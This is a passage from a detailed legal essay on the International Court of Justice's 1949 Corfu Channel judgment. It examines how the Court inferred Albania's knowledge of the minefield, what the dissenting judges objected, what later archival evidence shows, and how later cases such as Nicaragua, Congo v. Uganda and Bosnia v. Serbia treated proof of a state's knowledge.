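# The Corfu Channel knowledge standard: what a state must know before it has to warn or prevent

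## The Corfu Channel case and what the Court decided

The Corfu Channel case was a dispute between the United Kingdom and Albania over a minefield in Albanian waters. Mines there damaged two British destroyers on 22 October 1946 and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague that hears disputes between states, ruled in 1949 on what was its first such dispute. The judges never established who had laid the mines, but they held Albania responsible because it knew the mines were there and warned nobody.

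International lawyers still cite the 1949 judgment when harm crosses from one country into another and the government of the first denies any part in it. The hard question is usually what a government has to know about a danger on its territory before it must warn others or step in, whether the danger is a minefield, a hacking operation or an experiment at a private AI company. The judgment answers that question for one set of facts, and lawyers have disagreed since then about how far the answer applies to other cases.

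### Shots, mines and a sweep

The North Corfu Channel is a narrow strait between the Greek island of Corfu and the Albanian mainland, and ships using it pass through Albanian waters. The area was tense in 1946. Greece claimed part of southern Albania and considered itself technically at war with the country, while Albania's new communist government was closely allied with Yugoslavia. On 15 May an Albanian coastal battery near the town of Saranda fired on two British cruisers, *Orion* and *Superb*. According to *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice's judgment on liability, the battery fired 12 to 20 rounds over 12 minutes, starting after the ships had passed, and hit neither of them.

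Britain protested that its ships had a right of innocent passage through a strait like this one, meaning they could pass peacefully without the coastal state's permission. Albania replied that foreign ships did need its permission. The exchange of notes ended on 2 August, when Britain warned that its ships would return fire if fired on again. On 21 September the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, asked its Mediterranean commander whether any of his ships had used the strait since August, saying the government wanted to know whether the Albanians had "learnt to behave themselves". He answered that four ships would go through on 22 October.

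The cruisers *Mauritius* and *Leander* and the destroyers *Saumarez* and *Volage* left Corfu that afternoon. They followed a route that the Royal Navy had swept for mines in October 1944 and checked again in early 1945, finding nothing. Shortly before three o'clock *Saumarez* struck a mine off Saranda. *Volage* took her in tow, struck another mine about eighty minutes later, and still managed to bring her back to Corfu. The British count was 44 dead and 42 injured. (The Court's unofficial summary, the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, gives 45 dead.)

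Britain then announced that it would sweep the channel. Albania refused to allow this inside its territorial waters, and later proposed a joint commission to decide which waters counted as the channel. The British navy went ahead anyway on 12 and 13 November, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by. Its minesweepers cut 22 moored mines, all of the German GY type, where the destroyers had been damaged.

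Albania suggested that someone might have laid this minefield after the explosions. The Court found that too improbable to accept, because it would have meant that at least two other mines of similar power had been lying in a channel already swept three times, and that both destroyers had happened to hit them, close together, on the same afternoon.

In April 1947 the UN Security Council recommended that the two governments take the dispute to the Court. Albania objected to the Court's jurisdiction but failed, and in March 1948 the two governments signed an agreement to submit two questions to the Court. The first was whether Albania was responsible for the explosions and the loss of life, and whether it owed compensation. The second was whether the Royal Navy had violated Albanian sovereignty, either by the passage in October or by the sweep in November.

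### Three accusations, one of which succeeded

Britain made three alternative claims against Albania, starting with the gravest. It first claimed that Albania had laid the mines itself. Failing that, it alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. If the Court accepted neither claim, Britain argued that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it.

Britain never withdrew the charge that Albania laid the mines, but it hardly argued it. Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats along its whole coast, and Britain offered no evidence to counter this. The Court said it did not need to consider the charge further.

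The connivance charge took up far more of the hearings. It rested mainly on the testimony of Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers at the port of Sibenik. He said the ships left about 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions. The Court sent two naval experts to Sibenik to check. Without deciding whether Kovacic was truthful, it then found that what he had seen himself did not prove that those ships laid mines off Saranda, and that the rest of his account was hearsay. Britain also pointed to Yugoslavia's supposed stock of GY mines and to its treaty of friendship with Albania, signed in July 1946. But nobody had proved that Yugoslavia owned any GY mines, and even a close alliance is not evidence that the allies committed a particular crime together. The Court concluded that Britain had not reached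 the degree of certainty needed for a charge of "such exceptional gravity", and that the minelayers remained unknown.

Britain won on its remaining and least demanding claim, that Albania knew about the minefield. For this claim, Britain did not have to name the minelayers or show any understanding between them and the Albanian government. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without that government's knowledge. It inferred this mainly from the close watch Albania kept on the strait and from how easily its lookouts could have seen the work.

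### What the archives have added

Historians have since read some papers that the Court never saw, and these suggest that the connivance charge was true. The fullest account in English, Lalaj's *Burning Secrets of the Corfu Channel Incident* (2014), draws on Albanian military, party and foreign ministry files. On 10 September 1946 the Yugoslav General Staff told its mission in Tirana to inform the Albanian chief of staff, Mehmet Shehu, that a ship was ready to mine the Albanian coast. The General Staff had 100 mines available and suggested laying some off Saranda. A week later three Yugoslav ships arrived at an Albanian island, and Shehu ordered the island's command to shelter them.

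The most telling document is a report that Koçi Xoxe, the Albanian interior minister, sent to his Yugoslav counterpart two days after the explosions. Xoxe wrote that the British ship had hit a mine "within the zone mined by us". (The Serbian translation softened this to "our mined zone".) In January 1957 Shehu, by then prime minister, told a visiting Chinese delegation that Tito, the Yugoslav leader, had proposed mining the channel. He said he had agreed after getting the consent of Albania's leader, Enver Hoxha, and that Yugoslav sailors had helped lay the mines.

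Shehu was speaking more than ten years after the event, and Albania had broken with Yugoslavia in 1948, so he had some reason to say the idea was Tito's. But he was also incriminating himself and Hoxha, which people seldom do for convenience. His claim that only he, Hoxha and a single sailor knew about it on the Albanian side looks wrong, because Xoxe was evidently aware of it by 24 October 1946.

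Yugoslav files support the same conclusion. In the Slovene-language study *Incidenti v Krfskem prelivu*, Hadalin (2010) calls the Yugoslav role unambiguous and cites a report in which the Yugoslav naval command admitted that the British had correct information.

When the ships laid the mines is much less clear, because the report on the operation is missing from the Albanian archives. Lalaj infers the night of 18 to 19 September, since on the 19th Shehu banned all sea travel between Saranda and the port of Durrës. Britain had argued for a date about a month later, and if the Yugoslav admission that Hadalin found also covered the timing, it does not fit well with September. If the September date is right, the October voyage that Kovacic described may have been unrelated to this minefield. So the evidence that the two governments mined the channel together is fairly strong, but the date is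 still guesswork. None of this shows that the Court was wrong to reject the connivance charge on the evidence before it.

### What Albania owed, and how the judges voted

Having found that Albania knew of the minefield in its waters, the Court held that Albania had a duty to notify shipping in general and to warn the British squadron as it approached. Albania did neither, although the Court found that there had been time at least to warn the squadron.

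Britain had based the duty to notify partly on a Hague Convention of 1907 about naval mines. The Court set that treaty aside because it applies in wartime, and relied instead on three principles that it called general and well recognised:

- elementary considerations of humanity, which it thought even more exacting in peace than in war;
- the freedom of maritime communication;
- every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that infringe the rights of other states.

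Of the three principles, only the last is of much use for dangers other than ships and mines, and later lawyers have extended it the furthest. The word "knowingly" makes knowledge a requirement. The Court gave very little reasoning for the principle. It cited no treaty or earlier decision for any of the three, and it hardly needed to, because Albania's own counsel had accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time to warn ships. The parties disputed whether Albania knew, and the rule itself was largely unopposed, which is a reason for caution in relying on its exact wording.

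The judges divided as follows.

| Question | Result | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Is Albania responsible for the explosions, the damage and the deaths? | Yes | 11 to 5 |
| Did the British passage of 22 October violate Albanian sovereignty? | No | 14 to 2 |
| Did the British sweep of 12 and 13 November violate it? | Yes | Unanimous |

The Court held that warships may pass through an international strait in peacetime without permission if their passage is innocent, and that the British passage in October was innocent. Britain had refused to produce the squadron's orders, citing naval secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it. The orders, which are now public, provided for a retaliatory attack by sea and air if the Albanian guns opened fire, according to Lalaj, who relies on the legal scholar Anthony Carty. The British Attorney General privately described the exercise as a "trailing of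 our coats", meaning an invitation to a fight.

Britain said it had to sweep the mines to secure them as evidence before someone removed them, and it defended the sweep as both a form of lawful intervention and self-help. The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It regarded the supposed right of intervention as "the manifestation of a policy of force", and said only powerful states would be able to use such a right. The Court accepted Albania's complete failure to carry out its duties after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance, but still found that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. Albania did not ask for money for this violation, and the Court held that declaring the sweep unlawful was sufficient redress.

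The Court fixed the compensation in a separate judgment in December 1949. Albania disputed the Court's power to set a figure and stayed away from the hearing, so the Court had two Dutch naval experts check the British sums. The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Assessment of the Amount of Compensation)* (1949) records an award of £843,947, made by 12 votes to 2: £700,087 for the total loss of *Saumarez*, £93,812 for *Volage*, and £50,048 for pensions and other costs of the deaths and injuries. The experts had valued the loss of *Saumarez* somewhat higher, but the Court could not award more than Britain had claimed. According to Hansard (1950), the record of parliamentary debates, a minister told the House of Commons the following March that the award was the full amount sought.

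Britain took more than forty years to collect the compensation. In talks in Paris in 1950 and 1951, Britain was willing to accept half, but the Albanian negotiator had orders to offer no more than £40,000. Britain also had some control over gold that German forces had taken from the Albanian national bank's account in Rome in 1943. The Allies had recovered the gold in 1945 and kept it. The two governments agreed terms in 1992 and completed the deal in 1996. According to Lalaj, Albania received about 1,574 kilograms of gold and Britain received $2 million.

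### Answering for an act and answering for an omission

The case falls under the law of state responsibility, which sets out when a state has committed an international wrong and what it then owes. A claimant must show that the conduct counts as the state's own and that it broke one of the state's obligations.

The first of those steps is called attribution. Whatever a state organ does in its official capacity counts as the state's act, and state organs include soldiers, coastguards and local authorities as well as ministers. The acts of private people, such as smugglers using the state's ports, ordinarily do not count unless there is some further link, for example instructions from the government.

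A state that is not responsible for a private group's act may still have to answer for how its own officials dealt with it. Suppose a private gang lays mines off a coast, and the coastguard watches and tells nobody. The minelaying is the gang's act, but if the state had a duty to warn, it commits a separate wrong by staying silent. The Court applied this reasoning to Albania. Because the minelayers were unknown, it had no basis for attributing the minelaying to the Albanian state. It instead held Albania responsible for the "grave omissions" of its authorities, who had attempted nothing to prevent the disaster.

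The Court answered the question as the parties had put it and declared Albania responsible for the explosions themselves, even though its fault was failing to warn of the mines. Britain recovered everything it claimed, and the Court never discussed whether a state should owe less compensation for such an omission than for laying the mines.

Duties of this kind now usually fall under due diligence, the care a state must reasonably take to stop harm to others from its territory. The majority did not use the phrase in 1949, though lawyers often trace the idea to its words about knowingly allowing harmful use of territory. Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, which means the state must make proper efforts but does not break the duty merely because harm occurs. If the Albanian coastguards had signalled a warning and the British captains had sailed on regardless, Albania would presumably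 have met its duty to warn them, even though just as many sailors might have died.

The explosions alone did not prove Albania responsible. Britain had to show that Albania knew about the mines, and the Court found that it had actual knowledge, meaning that the state's own organs were aware of them. Whether a state also answers for constructive knowledge, meaning what it should have known but did not, is a separate and much disputed question. Albania denied knowing anything about the mines before 22 October, and Britain had no direct proof that it did.

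## How the Court inferred that Albania knew

Britain had no witness who had heard an Albanian official speak of the mines before 22 October, and no document that mentioned them. It could only point to the minefield's closeness to a coast that Albania guarded, and to the Albanian government's odd behaviour after the mines exploded. The International Court of Justice thought this was enough. Six of the sixteen judges disagreed, and their objections help identify the weaknesses in the majority's argument.

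### What control of territory proves

The Court first held that a state's control over its land and waters does not by itself show that the state knew, or ought to have known, about every unlawful act there, or that it knew who was behind it. Control alone also does not shift the burden of proof, which determines which party must prove a fact or lose on that point. Albania therefore did not have to prove its ignorance just because the mines were in its waters.

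But when something unlawful happens on a state's territory, other governments may ask it for an explanation, and the Court held that the state cannot evade the request by replying only that it does not know what happened or who did it. The state may, "up to a certain point", have to describe how it used its own means of finding out. The judges did not say where that point lies or what follows if the state refuses. Judging by how they treated Albania, a refusal would count as further evidence but would not decide the case.

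A state's exclusive control over its territory often keeps evidence out of a victim's reach. British officers, for example, could not go ashore at Saranda to question the look-outs and read their logs. The Court therefore allowed a victim in that position a "more liberal recourse" to circumstantial evidence and to inferences of fact, which are conclusions about an unproved fact drawn from proved ones. It gave special weight to a series of linked facts that lead logically to a single conclusion. But the inferences had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". So the rule relaxes the kind of evidence a victim may use, but the court must still be about as certain as an English criminal court would have to be to convict.

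The two governments had argued over that standard. Britain said a conclusion beyond reasonable doubt was enough, even if another explanation remained conceivable. Albania wanted the conclusion to be the only possible one. Albania had appointed Ečer, a Czechoslovak law professor, to the bench for this case because the Court had no Albanian judge. In *Dissenting opinion by Judge ad hoc Ečer (translation)*, Ečer (1949) took a position between the two governments. He asked whether knowledge was the only *rational* conclusion, and held that if the facts fitted two rational conclusions, the judge must choose the one that favours the accused. His test was close to the majority's, so they mainly disagreed about whether the evidence met it.

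In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Krylov*, the Soviet judge raised the more basic question of whether a court could hold one state responsible to another on indirect evidence at all. He was sure it could not do so on evidence like this, with a state's honour at stake. The Brazilian judge, Azevedo (1949), accepted indirect evidence. His *Dissenting opinion by Judge Azevedo (translation)* points out that courts can properly pass even a death sentence on it, and says an international court would go too far if it insisted on eyewitnesses. His refusal to find knowledge in this case is more telling because he accepted this kind of proof.

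*Corfu Channel Case*, an early comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, argued that the Court's distinction between types of evidence had shifted the burden of proof in practice, whatever the Court said. This is partly right. Once Britain had shown that the coast was easy to watch, Albania needed to show that its watch had failed, and the majority gave little weight to the witnesses who said it had. But Britain first had to produce the facts about the coast, which it would not have needed to do if the burden had truly shifted.

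### How Albania behaved before and after the explosions

The majority divided its evidence into two series of facts, which it thought corroborated each other. The first concerned Albania's conduct.

From May 1946 at the latest, Albania kept a close watch on the strait. It demanded in diplomatic notes that foreign ships ask permission to pass. Its battery had fired towards the British cruisers under a standing "General Order", and a week after the explosions Albania fired again, at a tug and barges belonging to UNRRA, a United Nations relief agency. In February 1947 its delegate described this vigilance to the Security Council. By the end of the hearings, both governments agreed that the minefield was recent, so someone must have laid it while Albania was watching. For that reason alone, the Court found Albania's claim of ignorance somewhat improbable.

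Albania told the Court a different story about its coastguards. Its pleadings insisted that it could not keep an effective watch, and three Albanian witnesses described a feeble system. The Polish judge largely believed them. Winiarski (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Winiarski*, noted that the coastal commander was away in the days around 22 October, that the harbour-master standing in for him did not seem very efficient, and that by the witnesses' account the guard was thinner still at night. Ečer added that the diplomatic notes proved only that Albania claimed a right to control its waters. A government accused of knowing something has an obvious reason to run down its own look-outs, so the witnesses deserve some suspicion. But the notes do show what Albania wanted its coastguards to do and not how well they did it. (Azevedo thought that a poor watch would make Albania negligent,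 which is a separate question.)

The Egyptian judge, Badawi Pasha (1949), suggested in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha (translation)* that Albania was watching for Greek raiders landing from small boats, and that guards posted for that would not necessarily recognise minelaying at night some way offshore. This argument is only half persuasive, because a guard who can spot a small boat in the dark should at least notice a ship.

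The majority also relied on testimony from Captain Ali Shtino, who had replaced the coastal commander for about two weeks before the explosions. Shtino said he had received an order that look-outs must report every movement in the channel to him, and that "no action would be taken on our part". The majority did not explain what it inferred from this. Ečer guessed that his colleagues saw an instruction to leave the minelayers alone, and he objected that Shtino had been answering questions about the gunfire of 15 May. On that reading, the order not to act was meant to prevent another shooting. Ečer's reading is the more natural one, but it explains only the second half of the order. Look-outs who had to report every movement should still have reported minelayers. If historians are right that the ships laid the mines in mid-September, which the Court had no way of knowing, Shtino took over about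 three weeks too late for his order to matter.

The majority was struck by what Albania failed to do after the explosions. In telegrams to the UN Secretary-General on 13 and 27 November, Albania protested against the British sweep but not against the laying of the minefield, which would have been a far more serious violation of its sovereignty if done without its consent. Albania did not notify shipping of the mines even after the sweep. Greece immediately set up a commission to investigate the explosions, but Albania held no inquiry. The Court thought this behaviour would make sense if Albania had known about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

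Ečer answered these points one by one:

- On the evidence before the Court, Albania first learned that the sweep had found a minefield from a British note of 9 December, after both telegrams.
- Its reply of 21 December expressed deep regret and called the minelaying inhuman.
- The job of announcing newly found minefields belonged to the international mine clearance board in London.
- Albania had agreed to a sweep in principle, subject to its proposed joint commission.

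The majority wrote that Albania was "fully aware" of the discovery when it sent the telegrams, but cited nothing to support this. The sweep took place in daylight close to the shore, so coastguards may well have seen mines come to the surface. But Albania sent the first telegram on the same day as the sweep, which ended only towards nightfall, so the lack of any mention of mines proves very little. The second telegram, sent two weeks later, is better evidence, provided somebody on the coast had reported what the British ships were pulling up.

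None of Ečer's answers explains the missing inquiry. A state should investigate an explosion that kills dozens of foreign sailors in its waters, whether or not it has heard of a minefield. The other dissenters said the failure had too many possible causes. Krylov noted that the government was new and had no experts in international law. Badawi Pasha warned against treating a state like a nervous suspect, because its conduct may result from internal compromises or foreign advice, and he observed that innocent people can look guilty both by fumbling and by protesting too loudly. Winiarski thought the failure to investigate was better treated as a separate ground of responsibility than as proof of knowledge. Albania's leaders could also quite plausibly have known nothing before 22 October, then suspected their Yugoslav allies and decided not to ask. Albania's silence is some evidence that it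 knew, but it does not by itself show whether the government had known all along or preferred not to find out.

Ečer made two weaker arguments for Albania. He noted that Albania wanted diplomatic relations with Britain in 1946, and asked why it would ruin its chances. He also argued that a government that knew of the mines would have used the three weeks before the sweep to remove them. Azevedo rejected the second argument because the British were watching and clearing mines is much harder than laying them. But he thought Albania's complaints to the United Nations counted in its favour, because people with something to hide do not usually call in the authorities.

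### What the coastguards could have seen

The second series of facts was physical, and the majority relied on it more heavily. In December 1948 the Court appointed three naval officers, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, to advise it. The judgment includes their reports and their answers to the judges' questions as annexes, so readers can check how the majority used them.

The experts worked out that surface ships had laid at least 24 mines in two methodical rows. The rows blocked the channel to ships drawing about ten feet or more and also closed the entrance to Saranda Bay. At six knots, the minelayers would have spent two to two and a half hours in the waters that Albania watched. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, so the ships must have passed about that close. The experts thought the Albanian authorities could not have missed them in daylight, but said they knew too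 little about the conditions at night to be definite. In trials elsewhere, they had found that the noise of mines on their rails carried faintly for about 1,200 metres and a splash for about 650, and that other noise quickly drowned out both.

The Court found this inconclusive and sent the experts to the coast. The Norwegian expert was too ill to travel, so the other two went. On the moonless evening of 28 January 1949, one waited with the parties' experts at St George's Monastery, on a hill above the strait, where Albania had a look-out post. The other sailed along the line of the eastern row of mines in a blacked-out motor ship. The ship was 27 metres long and low in the water, with no bridge, wheelhouse or funnel, so it was probably harder to spot than a real minelayer.

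The party on the hill heard the motor at 1,800 metres. They first saw the ship briefly at 670 metres, before trees hid it. (Some copies of the judgment give 570 metres, but the experts' report has 670.) They saw it clearly again at about 800 metres and followed it until it disappeared at about 1,900. The experts called it "indisputable" that coastguards must have noticed the minelaying if the weather was normal and they kept a normal look-out with binoculars at the monastery, at Cape Kiephali to the north and at Denta Point.

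Krylov pointed out how favourable the test had been. The night was calm and clear, and the observers knew when the ship had left port. They had to spot it at 670 to 800 metres, whereas the nearest mine was 2,000 metres from the monastery. The distance is his strongest point, because a ship laying the mines could have stayed at the limit of what the observers saw. The experts answered that ships laying from the south would have come much closer to the monastery to take their bearings.

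Denta Point matters because it is the headland nearest the mines, and the 500 metres that the majority stressed is measured from this part of the coast. The experts landed there and found trenches, machine-gun positions and a newspaper from September 1948, from which they concluded that Albania had kept guards there until then. But Italian troops had dug the trenches, and a newspaper from 1948 is weak evidence of guards in 1946. The Court accepted that nobody had proved there was a post at Denta Point when the mines were laid, and said it would rely on the other two posts, at Cape Kiephali and the monastery. It wrote that ships laying mines from north to south would have been visible from Cape Kiephali, and ships laying them from south to north would have been visible from both posts.

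The experts reached those conclusions in their report of 8 February, in which they assumed that the ships came from the north and returned there. Four days later, in reply to Krylov, they also considered ships that came from the south and returned there.

| Ships came from and returned to | Direction of laying | Cape Kiephali | St George's Monastery | Denta Point, if guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
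| North | North to south | Would see them | Might not | Must see them |
| North | South to north | Would see them | Would see them | Must see them |
| South | North to south | Would not | Might not | Must see them |
| South | South to north | Would not | Must see them | Must see them |

In the third row, none of Albania's known posts would necessarily have seen anything. This case is plausible, because the experts thought that ships heading home to the north would lay their mines from the south to avoid crossing their own minefield, and by the same reasoning ships heading home to the south would lay them from the north. The majority had these answers but did not discuss them. If the minelayers were Yugoslav, they would have come from the north and this problem would not arise, but the Court had just held that the minelayers were unknown.

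Another weakness in the majority's reliance on Cape Kiephali is that the experts never landed there or made a night test from it. They saw a house that looked ideal for a look-out and considered that sufficient.

The experts defined "normal" weather as visibility of 20 miles, a sky less than half covered, a light easterly breeze and no fog or rain. Ečer, Badawi Pasha and Judge Zoričić, the Yugoslav member of the Court, all objected that nobody knew the date of the minelaying, let alone the weather that night. The experts' first report contains a partial answer that the majority did not use. To place the mines so accurately, the crews needed to see landmarks on the coast and take bearings from them, and it is easier to see a ship from the shore than the shore from a ship. Weather bad enough to hide the minelayers would therefore probably have been too bad for them to work in. This does not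 address the possibility that the look-outs were asleep. Albanian officials told the experts in 1949 that the men at the monastery slept at night and watched only by day. The experts were sceptical, since two soldiers with rifles had stopped their party on the path up that same evening.

Zoričić argued that even if a look-out had seen the ships, nothing proved he ought to have realised they were laying mines. When Zoričić asked the experts about this, they confirmed that in several places they had meant that the ships themselves would have drawn attention. The majority did not address the difference between seeing the ships and recognising that they were laying mines. A guard who watched darkened ships move up and down a closed stretch of water for two hours would surely have suspected something, but that suspicion would not amount to knowledge of a minefield.

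The report also had to go up the chain of command. The majority reasoned that even if the ships had laid the mines on the last possible night, Albania had time to act, because the coastal commander heard from the monastery about the British squadron at about one o'clock, nearly two hours before the first explosion. This assumes that the commander already knew about the mines, but the commander that day, Shtino, had testified that he knew of none. As Ečer complained, the majority neither mentioned this testimony nor gave any reason to disbelieve it.

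### Why knowledge succeeded where connivance failed

The Court had treated the charge of connivance with Yugoslavia much more sceptically. Its experts went to Sibenik to check the story of Karel Kovacic, the former Yugoslav officer. They found that he could have seen the two ships and the loading of mines from a passing launch, but not the gloss of fresh paint on the mines, because the cove was in shadow. The land would also have hidden the ships from the terrace where he said he saw them again that evening. The experts did confirm that his most important observation was possible, so Krylov went too far in thinking that the visit had robbed his testimony of all value. The larger problem was that Kovacic's account of the minelaying itself came from an unnamed officer, who had heard about it from another officer.

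The surrounding facts did not prove that Yugoslavia laid the mines either. The experts saw German ground mines in the tunnels at Sibenik but reported no GY mines. They found that a Yugoslav minesweeper of the right class could have carried 18 to 20 GY mines, so Yugoslavia could have laid them if it had them.

The majority never explained why a charge as grave as connivance needed more certainty. Ečer gave the usual reason, citing an English treatise on evidence, that attaching the stigma of a crime to someone requires greater assurance, and he thought this even truer of a state. But the majority had already required proof beyond reasonable doubt for knowledge, and it is hard to see what a stricter test would be. Winiarski objected that accusing a state of knowing about the mines and keeping quiet was also exceptionally grave and should require the same certainty. The two charges probably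 differed mostly in how much Britain had to prove, because the charge of knowledge did not depend on who had laid the mines.

Winiarski and Badawi Pasha had a cleverer objection, based on a concession by Britain. In its closing speeches Britain accepted that the local coastguards might have seen and heard nothing, because the two governments could have arranged the minelaying between their capitals. Britain now used the visibility of the coast to argue that the risk of discovery was so great that nobody would have dared to lay mines there without Albania's consent. But if Albania's government knew because it had consented, that was connivance, which the Court had found unproved. Its knowledge could instead have come from coastguards' reports of the ships, but Britain had conceded that they might have seen none. Badawi Pasha concluded that evidence too weak to prove connivance could not prove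 knowledge that followed from connivance.

The majority replied briefly that it was looking for knowledge "independently of any connivance", and that the relevant facts might differ. It was also free to trust its own experts over a British concession about what guards might have missed. It could have given a fuller reply. Suppose a judge thinks it 60 per cent likely that the government arranged the minelaying, and 35 per cent likely that it had no part in the plan but learned of it from its coastguards. Neither story is proved, yet the chance that Albania knew is 95 per cent. Badawi Pasha treats an unproved story as if it were false. But the majority never set out this reasoning, and if the possibility of connivance is given no weight, its case rests on look-outs whom nobody can place at the right spot on the right night.

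Azevedo came closest to weighing the evidence as a whole. He thought that in ordinary circumstances the Albanian government must have taken part in the minelaying or at least known of it. But he did not find that it knew, because the author, date and method of the minelaying were unknown. His reasoning amounts to a strong probability with some reasonable doubt left. On the evidence the judges had, that position seems more faithful to the majority's own test than the majority's conclusion was.

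If the archival evidence that Albania's leaders had agreed to the minefield is correct, they knew about it from the start, whatever the guards at Saranda saw. The majority was therefore probably right that Albania knew, although it based that conclusion on what the guards would have seen instead of what the leaders knew.

### The orders Britain kept back

Britain also withheld evidence, although it concerned the squadron's passage and had no bearing on what Albania knew. The day after the explosions, the commander of *Volage* reported that his ship had made the most of its chance to study the Albanian defences. He also referred to orders called XCU, which Krylov said stood for "Exercise Corfu". The Court asked for the orders in December 1948, but Britain refused, and its witnesses declined to answer questions about them.

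Without the orders, the majority relied on what had happened. The British agent had stated that the orders dealt only with possible fire from the shore. The judges also had evidence that the ships' guns were in their normal peacetime position, and they noted that the squadron had not responded with force even after two of its ships struck mines. The limited information that has since emerged about a planned retaliation is consistent with the agent's description.

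Ečer asked why a legitimate purpose would need to be hidden. He thought that the refusal raised a real suspicion but could not outweigh the presumption that states act lawfully, which he had also applied to Albania. Krylov declined to guess at the contents and judged the passage by the ships' behavior, which he considered intimidating.

The majority counted Albania's silence about the mines against it, but not Britain's refusal to hand over its naval orders. It could defend this difference, since it could judge the passage from the movements of the ships, which both sides had watched, whereas nobody outside Albania could observe what its government knew. But the majority's stated reason for helping Britain was that Albania controlled the evidence, and Britain controlled its naval orders just as completely. The Court's rule on exclusive control covers events on a state's territory and leaves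 open what a court should do when a government refuses to hand over its papers.

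## How later judgments have treated inferences about a state's knowledge

Since 1949 the International Court of Justice has often cited its Corfu reasoning on evidence, but it has seldom used that reasoning again to find that a government knew something it denied knowing. In the later cases the government was often too weak or too far from events to see or stop them, or the charge was much graver than a failure to warn. Some of these cases were about toleration or intent and not strictly about knowledge, but they are still relevant because judges have to infer a government's state of mind from what it did and what was happening around it.

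### Remote borders and weak governments

In the 1980s the United States armed the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. When Nicaragua sued, the United States answered that it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels were receiving weapons through Nicaragua, and then withdrew from the case. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice accepted that arms had crossed Nicaragua intermittently between July 1979 and early 1981 (para. 160). It did not accept that the Nicaraguan government was responsible, and it found too little evidence of significant traffic after early 1981.

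In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the Court repeated its 1949 ruling that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge. It then compared Nicaragua's failure to stop arms reaching rebels in El Salvador with the efforts of three other states (paragraphs 155 to 158). El Salvador could not keep the weapons out. Honduras, which nobody suspected of helping the rebels, apparently could not stop the weapons crossing its territory. The United States had also failed, despite having far better means of tracking traffic by land, sea and air. The Court thought it unreasonable to expect more diligence of Nicaragua than those three states had achieved together, and concluded that a limited traffic could well go on without the Nicaraguan government's knowledge.

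The comparison shows that a government doing its best might have missed the weapons or failed to stop them, but not that Nicaragua was doing its best. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, made this point in a long dissent. Under his questioning, David MacMichael, a former CIA analyst whom Nicaragua had called as a witness, had agreed that the Nicaraguan government was involved in the supply up to early 1981, so the majority's reasoning looks weak for that period.

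Weak capacity mattered even more in the dispute between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Congo sued over Uganda's 1998 invasion, and Uganda counter-claimed that Congo, known as Zaire until 1997, had let anti-Ugandan rebels shelter on its side of the border. The International Court of Justice rejected this allegation in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), at paragraph 301. The border area was mountainous and far from the capital, and the central government had almost no presence there. Rebels hostile to Zaire operated in the same mountains, and neither government could stop all these groups. On that evidence, the Court did not treat Zaire's inaction as toleration.

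The Court did not find that Zaire was ignorant of the rebels, and such a finding would have been hard to make. Zaire's inaction did not establish its consent, because a government that cannot act looks much the same from outside as one that does not want to.

In *Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans*, the Dutch judge observed that African governments sometimes support such movements but often "merely tolerate them" because they lack the means to repel them. He nevertheless voted against the majority on this point. He thought a state with a duty of vigilance should itself show what efforts it made and what difficulties it met, and Congo had shown very little for those years. Judge Tomka of Slovakia added that difficult terrain does not release a state from the duty. Their approach seems fairer to a neighbour, which cannot find out what orders the other government gave. It also fits the 1949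 remark that a state may have to explain how it used its means of obtaining information.

In the same judgment, the Court held Uganda responsible in Ituri, the Congolese district its army occupied, both for its own soldiers' conduct and for any lack of vigilance over other armed groups (paragraph 179). It also found that Ugandan commanders had done nothing to stop their troops looting. Much of the evidence came from a judicial commission that Uganda had set up to investigate the plunder. The Court had counted Albania's failure to hold an inquiry against it, but the findings of Uganda's inquiry helped Congo win, which gives a government concerned about liability some reason not to investigate its own conduct.

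### The gravity of the charge

The Court set its most demanding standard of proof in the case Bosnia brought against Serbia over genocide in the war of 1992 to 1995. In 2007 it held that charges of exceptional gravity need evidence that is "fully conclusive" (para. 209), citing the Corfu judgment. In 1949 the Court had used the phrase about gravity to explain why Britain failed to prove Albania's connivance with Yugoslavia, but in 2007 it turned the phrase into a general rule. For the lesser claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation (para. 210).

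This standard may not go far beyond the 1949 one. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, argues in the second part of his analysis on EJIL: Talk! that the Court avoided the words "beyond a reasonable doubt" because they belong to criminal trials, and that its standard is indistinguishable from that one in practice. If he is right, a claimant who alleges something less grave may now have an easier task than Britain did, because Britain had to meet the criminal standard even to prove that Albania knew.

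In its case against Serbia, Bosnia tried in two ways to show what the Serbian leadership knew about Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. The attempt to prove that Serbia was an accomplice failed. Bosnia had to show that the leadership supplied aid while aware that genocide was planned or under way. The Court held at paragraph 423 that there was no conclusive proof that Belgrade heard of the decision to kill the men when the Bosnian Serb command made it. The command had made the decision only shortly before the killings, which it carried out within a few days.

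Bosnia did prove that Belgrade was aware of the *risk*. Serbia had close political, military and financial ties with the Bosnian Serb army, and Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian president, had told the mediator David Owen in 1993 that he feared a bloodbath if Bosnian Serb troops entered Srebrenica. The Court concluded at paragraphs 436 to 438 that the leadership could hardly have been unaware of a serious danger once the army moved in. Much the same evidence had failed to prove that these officials knew of the plan. The Court also worded the duty to prevent to cover a state that should normally have learned of the risk. A claimant will usually find awareness of a risk much easier to prove than knowledge of a plan, because secret decisions leave few traces, while a danger builds up over months and others warn of it.

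### Ruling out the other explanations

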